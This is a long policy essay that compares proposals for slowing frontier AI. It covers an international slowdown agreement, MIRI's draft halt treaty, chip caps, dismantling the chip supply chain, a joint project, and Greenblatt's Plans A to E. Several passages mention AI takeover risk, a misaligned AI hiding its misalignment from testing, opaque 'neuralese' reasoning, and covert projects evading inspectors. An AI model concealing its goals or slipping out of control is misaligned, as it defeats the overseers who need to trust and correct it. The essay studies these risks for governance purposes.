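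Alexander accepts that an agreement between parties who distrust each other becomes impossible once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of computer a university might own. This is partly why he wants the plan finished within a decade or two.

Plan A might also make an algorithmic breakthrough more dangerous. As one reader noted, the plan holds algorithms back while the number of chips keeps growing, so a much better algorithm would have far more hardware to run on. Inspectors could stop companies from using it at declared sites as long as the agreement held.

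The critic who raised the objection would restrict what researchers can share with each other, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons. The critic would also place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what would happen if those laboratories found a very efficient algorithm. Both governments would know about it, and each could secretly run it on hardware too small for the other to find. The agreement would survive only if both were too afraid of the algorithm to use it. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay it would bring.

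Nobody in these exchanges explains how Plan A would keep working if someone found a dangerous algorithm that needs little compute. The replies give reasons to think this is unlikely to happen soon, which is reassuring for the early 2030s but less so for the long hold that follows.

### Judging algorithms case by case

Another critic accepts that slowing algorithms would be good but despairs of governments doing it, and wrote a short scenario to show why.

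An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, though its scores on standard benchmarks haven't changed, and they suspect that the paper left things out. They email the American regulator, which has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about bias in a European model, a dangerously persuasive Brazilian one, and a data centre in the ocean that is harming fish. By the time American and Indian officials make any progress, the Europeans and two American companies appear to have copied the technique. A month later, researchers find signs that it may make models more inclined to deceive people. The news takes another month to reach the president, who now has to persuade several other leaders to give up something their companies already use.

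The critic doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and expects that it would give an advantage to the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules. The critic has much more confidence in governments' ability to control chips, factories and the machines inside them, because these are physical objects.

Under Plan A, a technique can look harmless when the regulator approves it, and the evidence against it can arrive after every company has adopted it. This is a serious problem because it can happen without anyone being malicious or especially incompetent. Publishing the technique helps academics spot the problem, but it also helps other companies copy the technique.

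The ceiling on capability should be a safeguard however a company trained its model, but only to the extent that tests measure capability accurately. The Indian model became more capable without scoring higher on the usual tests. Plan A also requires companies to make a safety case for their systems, which puts more of the burden of showing that the systems are safe on the companies, though someone still has to judge whether the case is sound.

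AI assistants could help regulators keep up, though the critic expects them to help only somewhat and not to fix the dysfunction. Timing is also a problem, because regulators need the help starting in 2030 and top-expert-level AI doesn't arrive until the mid-2030s.

If Dean is right that regulation has to produce most of the slowdown, Plan A may slow progress only by a factor of two. That would still be worthwhile, because a covert project that relied on published algorithms would need twice as long to make the same progress.

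### What Plan A presupposes

Plan A needs a lot of verification capacity. Inspectors have to be able to tell whether the chips at a declared site are serving customers or training a model, whether a new model stays under the ceiling, and whether the research behind it is allowed. They need most of this capacity within about a year of the agreement, or the first pause has to continue.

The plan also needs both sides to account for nearly all the world's chips. If inspectors missed the 1.5 percent that Alexander allows for, a covert project could have about 3 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as the hidden Chinese project in the scenario.

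At first, each side has to believe that any covert project the other runs would be too slow to matter for at least a decade and couldn't steal the weights of a leading model. It doesn't have to be certain that no such project exists. In Plan A's forecast, confidence grows during the 2030s with better monitoring and reliable lie detectors, until both sides can be very sure by 2040. Nobody has yet built a lie detector good enough for this.

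Plan A also requires Chinese leaders to want the deal, and their interests may differ from China's. One reader points out that the plan would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, both absolutely and relative to those citizens. According to a reply in the launch discussion, these leaders would probably lose the race to the United States without the deal, which would put them in greater danger of losing power or even their lives. They don't yet seem to see AI this way, according to the same reply.

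Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, according to the 80,000 Hours summary, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. Both estimates are personal judgements. Someone who shared them but thought governments could maintain a complete halt for decades might reasonably refuse to accept a 15 percent risk.

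## Plan S: a halt on frontier development

Plan S would stop work on more capable AI everywhere for at least several years, while people kept using existing systems. Its supporters mostly share Kokotajlo's view of the danger but consider Plan A too risky. According to Mowshowitz, *AI 2040* is sympathetic to the idea but doesn't recommend it, because it expects such a halt to be unstable and hard to win support for.

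### What would end the halt

Versions of Plan S differ mainly in their exit conditions. The AI Futures Project gives four examples: progress on alignment, lie detectors, human intelligence enhancement and human uploads (working copies of people's brains on computers).

Alignment progress is the most direct condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI with commentary, suggests that this might require researchers to have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. The treaty allows decades for this because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

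Reliable lie detectors would mainly address distrust between governments. If inspectors could ask Chinese and American officials about secret projects and believe the answers, both countries could restart development without fearing that the other had cheated. But the AIs they then built might still be misaligned, so reliable lie detection alone seems too weak a condition for ending the halt.

Enhancement makes sense if alignment is too hard for people as they are now, but it would mean a very long halt. One commenter on the scenario, who is planning research on enhancing adults, thinks this is much harder than genetically engineering embryos, which will quite likely work within a couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up and learn the subject, so the halt might last forty years. Uploads might also provide better researchers, but it is even harder to predict when.

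### Why stop before the danger is clear

Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. If governments wait for clear evidence of danger, a dangerous model may already exist by the time they act. They would then have to control how people use it as well as what people train, which Scher and colleagues expect to require much more invasive inspections. Governments that halt development early enough can leave existing AI services running and focus on controlling training.

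This advantage shrinks as AI improves. According to the MIRI paper, the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much just by running. But AI companies already rely heavily on AI to write their code, and a halt that began in 2029 might have to restrict some uses of existing models from the start.

Plan A would have more capable AIs work on the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve it, and that systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people working with AIs to settle on wrong answers. He thinks that probably no method resembling today's can safely produce superintelligence, and that people already pushing forward would be unlikely to listen to anyone who told them so. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it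 might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft has fifteen articles and puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

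The two countries are the first members of an Executive Council, which must decide unanimously. A technical body under a director-general runs the inspections, and either country can veto its actions. Plan S centralizes more authority than Plan A allows. Other countries join for security and access to AI chips, or face pressure such as sanctions. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

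The draft limits the number of calculations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Governments would rather limit capability, but nobody can measure that before a model is trained. The last column shows how long each amount of training would take on 16 H100 chips, using the paper's assumptions about speed.

| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
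| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

A company that wants to train in the monitored range must show the technical body all its code and data. Inspectors from both superpowers must be at the site, and either can refuse permission. The company may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can stop the run if the model develops worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

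The next articles require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to put them in a declared site within 120 days. The owners still own the chips and can use them remotely. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operators have to switch them off. Chip factories stay open under inspection, although the Executive Council can limit their output.

### Why the limits are below existing models

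DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. This is three times the proposed limit. Repeating the run on sixteen H100s would take about six years. To finish in two months, a company would need nearly 600 H100s, which the treaty would require it to keep at a declared site, where inspectors would stop the run.

The company could still use DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek has published the weights and no treaty can recall them. But it couldn't change the model much, because the limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is about 3 percent of the compute DeepSeek used to train it.

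It may seem odd to ban a run that somebody has already done without causing a disaster. Scher and colleagues don't claim that a model of this size is dangerous. They want a margin for error, partly because algorithms improve. Historically, the amount of training needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, the cost of matching DeepSeek-V3 would be

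3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ FLOP after n years.

After one year, the compute needed to train such a model would be 10²⁴ FLOP, exactly at the limit. After a little over five years, it would be 10²² FLOP, and anyone with 16 H100s could train the model in a week without telling the inspectors. The low limit therefore provides a delay of a few years, which only a slowdown in research can extend.

Governments have accepted limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The AI treaty would be gentler in one way, since people could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. However, new general-purpose models would mostly be worse than the existing ones.

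### Changing the limits and enforcing them

All these numbers are guesses, as the paper states, so the draft includes a way to change them. The technical body tests models trained in the monitored range to see whether companies are getting more capability from the same amount of training. In an emergency, the director-general can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

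Scher and colleagues favor requiring consensus because it stops one government from weakening the limits under short-term pressure. Consensus also makes the limits hard to tighten. If algorithms keep improving despite the research ban, the Council will have to lower the limits repeatedly, and either superpower can block each reduction.

Consensus causes a worse problem for inspections of suspected secret sites, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. A country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only once the Council has agreed to send them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft would be stronger with a similar rule. As written, it relies on whistleblowers, to whom it offers asylum,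 and on each superpower spying on the other.

Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, any member can sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, provided there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The paper argues that spelling out these rules makes the deterrent work better. Its examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

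In those examples, strong countries attacked a much weaker one. It's hard to believe that either China or the US would treat a strike by the other on its data centres as legitimate, whatever the two had signed. The threat of force might make smaller countries comply, but between the superpowers, the halt would depend mostly on both fearing superintelligence and on each knowing that the other could start racing too.

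### The argument from simplicity

A rule against training anything new requires fewer judgements than a rule against training anything unsafe. Under Plan A, regulators must keep deciding whether safety cases are sound and how fast to raise the ceiling, while companies press for the next increase. One supporter of a halt, writing in the debate over *AI 2040*, thinks that nobody has worked out how to regulate carefully enough to tell good safety cases from bad ones, and that Plan A only makes sense if government turns out to be surprisingly good.

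The Indian company discussed earlier used harmless-looking training data that made its model cleverer and perhaps more deceptive. Under MIRI's treaty, a training run large enough to need monitoring could use only methods from the approved list. The regulator wouldn't have to work out whether a new method was dangerous, because the company couldn't use it until somebody had added it to the list.

MIRI's treaty still requires officials to choose the approved methods, grant exceptions and decide whether a piece of research would "significantly" increase a model's capabilities. These decisions are easier than Plan A's mainly because mistakes matter less. If inspectors wrongly approve a run of 10²³ FLOP, the result will probably be weaker than models people already use, whereas a run wrongly approved at Plan A's ceiling may produce the most capable AI in the world.

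Supporters also want a halt to break the companies' momentum. During Plan A's first pause, companies would expect to resume training soon, so they would have good reason to keep their teams together and plan the next model. One supporter also thinks the world would need several years to start treating each new training run as dangerous. That seems right, but a company that would tolerate a one-year pause might spend a great deal of money to prevent a halt of five or ten years. A halt may therefore be harder to start than Plan A, though simpler to run.

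Another advantage of a halt is that it sets an obvious line. Inspectors can more easily tell whether a company has trained a new model than whether a model is just below the level of a top human expert. Once governments allow some progress, no later stopping point stands out as clearly. MIRI's limit lacks part of this advantage, because 10²⁴ FLOP is arbitrary and a company could always ask why the limit shouldn't be 2 × 10²⁴.

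Plan S is simple only until the halt ends. Governments would then have to judge safety cases and decide how quickly to let AI improve, much as they would under Plan A, though they might do it better after several years of practice and research. Another supporter sees little difference between the plans at that stage and wonders why Plan A's advocates consider them substantially different. He thinks both need governments to get control of the race and differ mainly on what to aim for next. Lifland, who prefers Plan A, thinks the difference matters because an agreement might collapse before the halt had produced much useful research.

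### Human cloning and nuclear power

Supporters cite human cloning as a technology that people could have pursued and chose not to. The precedent is encouraging because a taboo among scientists did much to prevent cloning, without foreign inspectors in every laboratory. But hardly anyone wanted a clone, there was little money in making one, and no government feared that cloning would give a rival a military advantage. AI companies, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of customers, and both superpowers see AI as a source of military power.

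A taboo on cloning can also survive an occasional violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies, which broke a similar taboo. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the taboo survived. But a single superintelligence might not leave anyone a chance to punish its creator. Scher and colleagues make this point through a comparison with nuclear weapons. The non-proliferation treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs, and a treaty on superintelligence must prevent every such failure.

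Nuclear power is a better precedent for halting an industry that has momentum. It was valuable and had powerful backers, yet public fear, regulation and rising costs nearly stopped new construction in several Western countries. Existing reactors kept running, much as existing AIs would under Plan S.

However, China went on building reactors. Western governments could tolerate this because Chinese power stations didn't threaten their security, but they would not tolerate China training more powerful AI while they held back. Nuclear power shows that a country can stall a profitable technology at home, but it gives little reason to think that two rivals can both halt development and maintain the halt.

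### Banning research

The treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training AI outside monitored sites and on improving AI chips or their manufacture, because such advances would make cheating easier. Governments would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, as long as this work didn't advance general capabilities.

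Restricting research would be very intrusive. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think leaving research unrestricted would be worse. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's home computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

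The paper argues that compliance with such a ban could be checked because frontier development depends on few people. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to this work. Governments could keep in touch with that many people. Most researchers also want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would slow the work even if some people got away with breaking it.

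This is fairly convincing for research that needs large teams and thousands of chips, but the limits on chips and training already restrict that research. The ban matters most for a new approach that needs little hardware, because the treaty has no other protection against one. The ban is also hardest to check in that case, because about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, millions more know the basics, and the paper concedes that a few people could work on such an approach with ordinary computers.

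American law might not allow such a ban either. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would affect many more people, including university teachers whose subject has always been public.

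Another critic worries that the ban would slow alignment research, which benefits from experiments on capable models. The treaty lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, and one supporter expects the body to provide more computing power when safety researchers can show they need it. This would help, but a method that makes an AI easier to control may also make it more useful. The body would have to decide which experiments were worth the risk, making some of the judgements that the halt was meant to avoid.

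### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and investors would lose money. Inspections might also expose commercial or military secrets.

They also accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, but they argue that the race is more dangerous because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave control of it with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". This is a good reason to prefer the treaty to the race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to Plan A, which would also slow the race and let many companies and countries share the technology.

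The paper acknowledges that neither superpower is worried enough to sign, so it sketches a slower route. The two governments could begin by tracking chips and promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Later they would notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods before banning anything. Arms control has usually developed this way, but the approach is hard to reconcile with the case for stopping early, because companies would keep training more capable models while the governments built confidence, and the treaty would leave those models running.

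## Limiting hardware or running one joint project

Inspectors would find the research ban the hardest part of MIRI's treaty to check. Some planners would therefore leave research mostly unrestricted and limit hardware instead. Others would put all frontier development into a single international project, so that governments had only one programme to supervise closely.

### Counting chips

The AI Futures Project's term "GPU arms control" could mean a cap on how many AI chips a country holds or on how many it adds each year. An annual cap would eventually limit the total too, because chips wear out. If chips last five years and a country may add 10 million a year, its total levels off at about 50 million. Either cap would have to count computing power rather than chips, or countries could keep increasing their computing power by replacing old chips with better ones.

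The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors can also easily tell AI chips from ordinary electronics. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and the largest successful "decentralized" training run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

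People who disagree about where AI is going could still agree to cap hardware. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that today's language models are close to setting off an intelligence explosion, but would still aim policy at compute and chip factories, because a huge stock of chips makes a dangerous discovery worse no matter who makes it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, thinks applying arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI is a category error. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, and the contest as one over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This doesn't rule out counting chips, but it helps explain why governments would resist a cap. Unlike a limit on missiles, which costs the civilian economy almost nothing, a limit on chips affects every industry that uses AI.

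They would also have to agree on each country's share of compute. *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's place in AI, estimates that the United States will host about 70 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade and China about 15 percent. A freeze would make the American lead permanent, while equal caps would end it. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States, and Japan abandoned the treaty in the 1930s.

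### How much time a cap could buy

The estimate that tight limits on chips could gain 15 to 30 years comes from the AI Futures Project's launch discussion. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, made it after working on the scenario for months. The staff member thinks Plan A* would gain this much time in many possible futures, even if algorithms keep improving, but gave no calculation.

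The AI Futures Project's own figures suggest that the limits would have to be severe. If each tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, stretching a one-year explosion to 15–30 years would require a 30- to 80-fold cut. That would leave 1–3 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents used for AI research in the story's early 2029, so governments would have to take existing chips away from research as well as stop new ones.

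Whether this would be enough depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept tripling the efficiency of training every year, as they have historically, they would offset even an 80-fold cut in about four years, since 3⁴ = 81. The longer estimates assume that researchers with few chips also improve algorithms more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer some support for this. They studied time horizons, which measure the longest tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. But the model rules out runaway progress from software alone, which is what the planners fear. And data from years when both grew steadily are weak evidence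 about what would happen if one of them stopped.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson suggests banning new chips and chip factories, then letting AI improve slowly through better software. His main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments could build more chips later. If they began with a building boom instead, reversing it would mean destroying data centres that people had come to depend on.

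Davidson accepts that a chip cap might make alignment harder. A very large model can reason in words that people can read, but getting the same ability from fewer chips may require "neuralese", internal reasoning that people can't follow. To keep covert projects from benefiting, he would favour algorithms that work only at large scale, as Plan A does, and design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. This is sensible, but officials would again have to judge algorithms, which a chip cap was supposed to avoid.

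### Dismantling chip production

One participant in the launch discussion asked why governments willing to sign Plan A wouldn't dismantle the AI chip supply chain altogether. They would destroy many existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that the know-how was lost. The participant expected that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train cutting-edge AI again, which would give diplomats time to revive the agreement.

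The estimate of 10 to 20 years is a guess. China's long and unsuccessful effort to build its own supply chain, which Belfield mentions, suggests that rebuilding would be slow. But it could be faster than that effort suggests, because the countries rebuilding the supply chain would know that it could be done, and some of the engineers would still be alive.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* presents dismantling the supply chain as a way to avoid choosing between governments that spy on everyone and terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons. Without the chips, governments would have less reason to watch what people do with AI. They would still have to search for hidden hardware, but that is less intrusive than tracking researchers, which MIRI's treaty would do.

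The participant expected few effects outside the AI industry and a stock market loss at most twice Plan A's. Another commenter replied that investors would mind a hundred-year delay in explosive growth much more than a ten-year one. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of a future gain by about a quarter, and a hundred-year delay reduces it by about 95 percent. Plan A also allows a lot of growth in the meantime.

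The participant accepted this but pointed out that Plan A starts with a complete pause, and that investors wouldn't know whether it would end. The revised guess was that Plan A's initial crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as the crash from dismantling. Neither guess covers much of the effect on the wider economy. The most advanced factories also make processors for phones and computers, so the damage would depend heavily on how many older factories the agreement spared.

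### A hidden stock of 100,000 chips

A member of the AI Futures Project thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A, or better, but worried about covert projects. A project with 100,000 hidden GPUs would gain little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, but might gain a great deal if everyone else had stopped.

The relevant ratio is

legal advantage = legal chips used for frontier research ÷ hidden chips.

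The table treats each hidden GPU as one H100-equivalent and assumes that half of all legal chips go to research, as in early 2029.

| Situation | Legal research chips | Legal chips per hidden chip |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A in 2032, United States only | 2.5 billion | 25,000 |
| World stock frozen at its early 2029 level | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Research compute cut 80-fold | 1.25 million | About 13 |
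| All frontier research halted | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the covert project leads no matter how slowly it moves, and it might not be slow. At the speeds assumed in MIRI's treaty, 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about eight hours. The project member imagines a covert project in 2040 that has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient over the previous decade and is a few years from automating AI research, while the official negotiations about restarting development drag on.

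Governments would find it hard to rule out a stock this small. Even if they found as large a share of the world's chips as Alexander expects, they could still miss thirty times this many. The stock would not be hard to acquire either. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $4 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American export policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, which are more capable than H100s. Diverting about a tenth of those would supply the whole stock.

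The participant who proposed dismantling replied that governments that had just destroyed their own lithography machines would probably be too frightened of AI to cheat. If one did, the participant thought spies had an over 70 percent chance of finding the project, and expected other countries to bomb it. The participant added that a covert project would also have to build robots and factories to turn its AI into power, which people would notice in a world with little advanced computing. Under Plan A, the same project might take over some of the existing huge data centres and robot industries.

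Fear may not be enough to prevent cheating. As another commenter argued, each country gains from having somewhat more powerful AI than would be best for both. If they are more afraid, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still be tempted to exceed it. The participant replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

A better answer is that GPUs wear out. The participant believes most fail after about five years of use. If so, chips hidden in 2030 would mostly have failed well before 2040, and nobody would be making replacements. A covert project could keep spares in storage, but it would then have fewer chips running at any one time. The danger would be greatest in the first few years after dismantling. A halt that left the factories open would not have this advantage, because new chips could still be secretly diverted.

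Hardware limits need less verification capacity than Plan A because inspectors don't have to judge most research. But inspectors do have to account for a larger share of the chips, and be more confident that nobody has a covert project. Both requirements get stricter as the legal stock shrinks. For example, a loose cap that left 100 million research chips in use could tolerate a hidden stock that would undermine a near-total ban.

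### One project at the frontier

The case for a "CERN for AI" starts with cost. European countries share the original CERN because particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and small countries. Belfield thinks the same is happening with AI. He estimates that the data centre for the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

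But AI, unlike particle physics, has many military uses, so Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". He prefers an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contributed more got more technology and earlier access. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

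His project would grow in five phases. Governments would agree on a pilot, run it, increase their investment if it went well, bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Separately, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulation and a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips.

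Because adversaries would join last, the project would be one side in a race for most of this time. Belfield expects the allies' lead to give them time to work on safety. He ranks an allied project above private and national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. However, he compares only Western projects, so his ranking doesn't show whether an allied project would be better than a deal with China. The Chinese government might see the project as an alliance pooling its resources to win while denying China chips.

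The partnership of bridge powers in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* would do even less to restrain a race. Its members would sell reliable AI and act as trusted brokers, but they couldn't make the United States and China slow down.

A project that included both superpowers would make verification easier at the frontier. American and Chinese staff would work in the same data centre, so neither government would have to infer from logs what the other's leading companies were training. Inspectors would still have to check that everyone else stayed behind, which would require knowing where nearly all the chips were. The gap in chips would also have to be large, because outsiders with a tenth of the project's chips and the same algorithms would be only about two years behind at the historical rate of progress.

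The project would be less vulnerable than a halt to a small covert rival, so it could tolerate more hidden chips. With 30 million chips, it would have 300 times as many as a hidden stock of 100,000. But it would lose this advantage if a member stole the model weights, and rival governments would have staff at the site where the world's best weights were kept. The project would therefore need much better security against theft than a halt would.

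### Who would control it

A joint project would also create the kind of monopoly that Plan A is meant to prevent. Belfield argues that several democratic governments making decisions together are less likely to misuse AI than one government or company. This is probably true, but if they did misuse it, nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to resist them, because the agreement would have forbidden anyone else to build it.

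*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how to restrain a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees could dissent anonymously through a representative. The project would also prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

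These safeguards would be harder to provide internationally, because no body like Congress would oversee an international project. The members could give the board its authority by treaty, but the government of whichever country hosted the data centre could still send in troops. If the board voted against this, it would need other governments willing to enforce its decision.

China might refuse to join even if the members solved this problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a stronger international consortium. Friedman is criticising Plan A, which would at least let China keep its own frontier companies. A single project would also require China to hold those companies back.

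## Plans for when political will is weaker

China or the United States might refuse every agreement described so far. One government, one company or a few employees could still reduce the danger, but they would have months or a few years instead of a decade.

### Sorting plans by political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a length of time for most of its plans. An abstract of the essay also includes a Plan E, for when hardly anyone is trying.

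| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they would do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and spend it on focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AIs |
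| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Use limited compute to get safety research out of AIs and prepare a handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

In a handoff, people let AIs take over AI research, including the work of aligning later AIs. A company following Plan C would have to do this sooner than it would like, because a competitor is only months behind. The abstract says the result might be "janky".

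The company would also have to decide when to use its lead. It could slow down while its AIs are still weak enough to control, or wait until they are capable enough to take over the research. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* favours waiting, even though the company might lose control before then, because this leaves more time to make the handoff safe. If the company had a six-month lead and spent four months on weaker models, it would have only two left to check the AIs before handing over the research. Waiting seems right if control methods work until the handoff, but if they fail earlier, the company will not safely reach the stage for which it saved its lead.

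Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough in any case. He told 80,000 Hours that developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart training with a different design. Testing won't reveal every problem, because an AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to. He also expects a safety tax, meaning that developers will have to give up some efficiency to build safer AI, which may need more compute or take longer to train.

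According to the abstract, Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements. Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A is about twice as high, though it covers any total catastrophe, not only an AI takeover. The gap between Greenblatt's two figures is still wide enough that a modest increase in political will could greatly reduce the risk.

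The abstract nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' leaders and staff. The person who gave this advice went on to co-write *AI 2040*. The advice is consistent with that work because the best plan for governments to adopt may not be the best one for a safety researcher to work on. If the chance of something like Plan A is 5 to 20 percent, as *AI 2040* estimates, the world will probably have to rely on something else.

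*AI 2040* includes short scenarios for its own versions of Plans B, C and D. In all three, the US tries to negotiate with China, but the talks fail because the US won't let China check whether the US is complying. By contrast, Plans B to D are usually presented as what the US would do if China were unwilling to make a deal.

### Regulating at home first

Richard Ngo objects to *AI 2040* partly because it treats rivalry with China as the main obstacle to regulation. He expects domestic politics to matter more. Republicans resent what they see as a decade of censorship by social media companies, and Democrats worry about the power of entrepreneurs like Elon Musk, so each party has reason to fear AI in the other's hands. China's leaders care a lot about stability and may also prefer to go carefully. If Ngo is right, both governments could slow down for domestic reasons. A later treaty would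 then be more robust because it would build on laws each country already had.

Kokotajlo mostly agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that his scenario was "too DC-brained". He thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if America had already made some sacrifices. Regulation could also start before 2029, when the scenario's agreement begins. If his timeline is right, 2029 may be too late.

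The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests four ways to do this. The group worked on them for less than a week and calls them tentative.

The simplest plan is a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. The government could order this with almost no preparation. Companies could still make existing models cheaper to run, and they might build up training data to use after the pause.

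A longer-lasting rule would divide each company's compute by use. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 percent to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. The safety requirement would start at about 5 percent and increase if the arrangement worked. Companies would also agree not to train on their customers' data, because otherwise they could use supposedly ordinary customers to generate training material.

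Alternatively, a rule could bar companies from using an AI for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress most if AI had become very good at research, which is when a slowdown would be most useful. People who doubt that AI will speed up research might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

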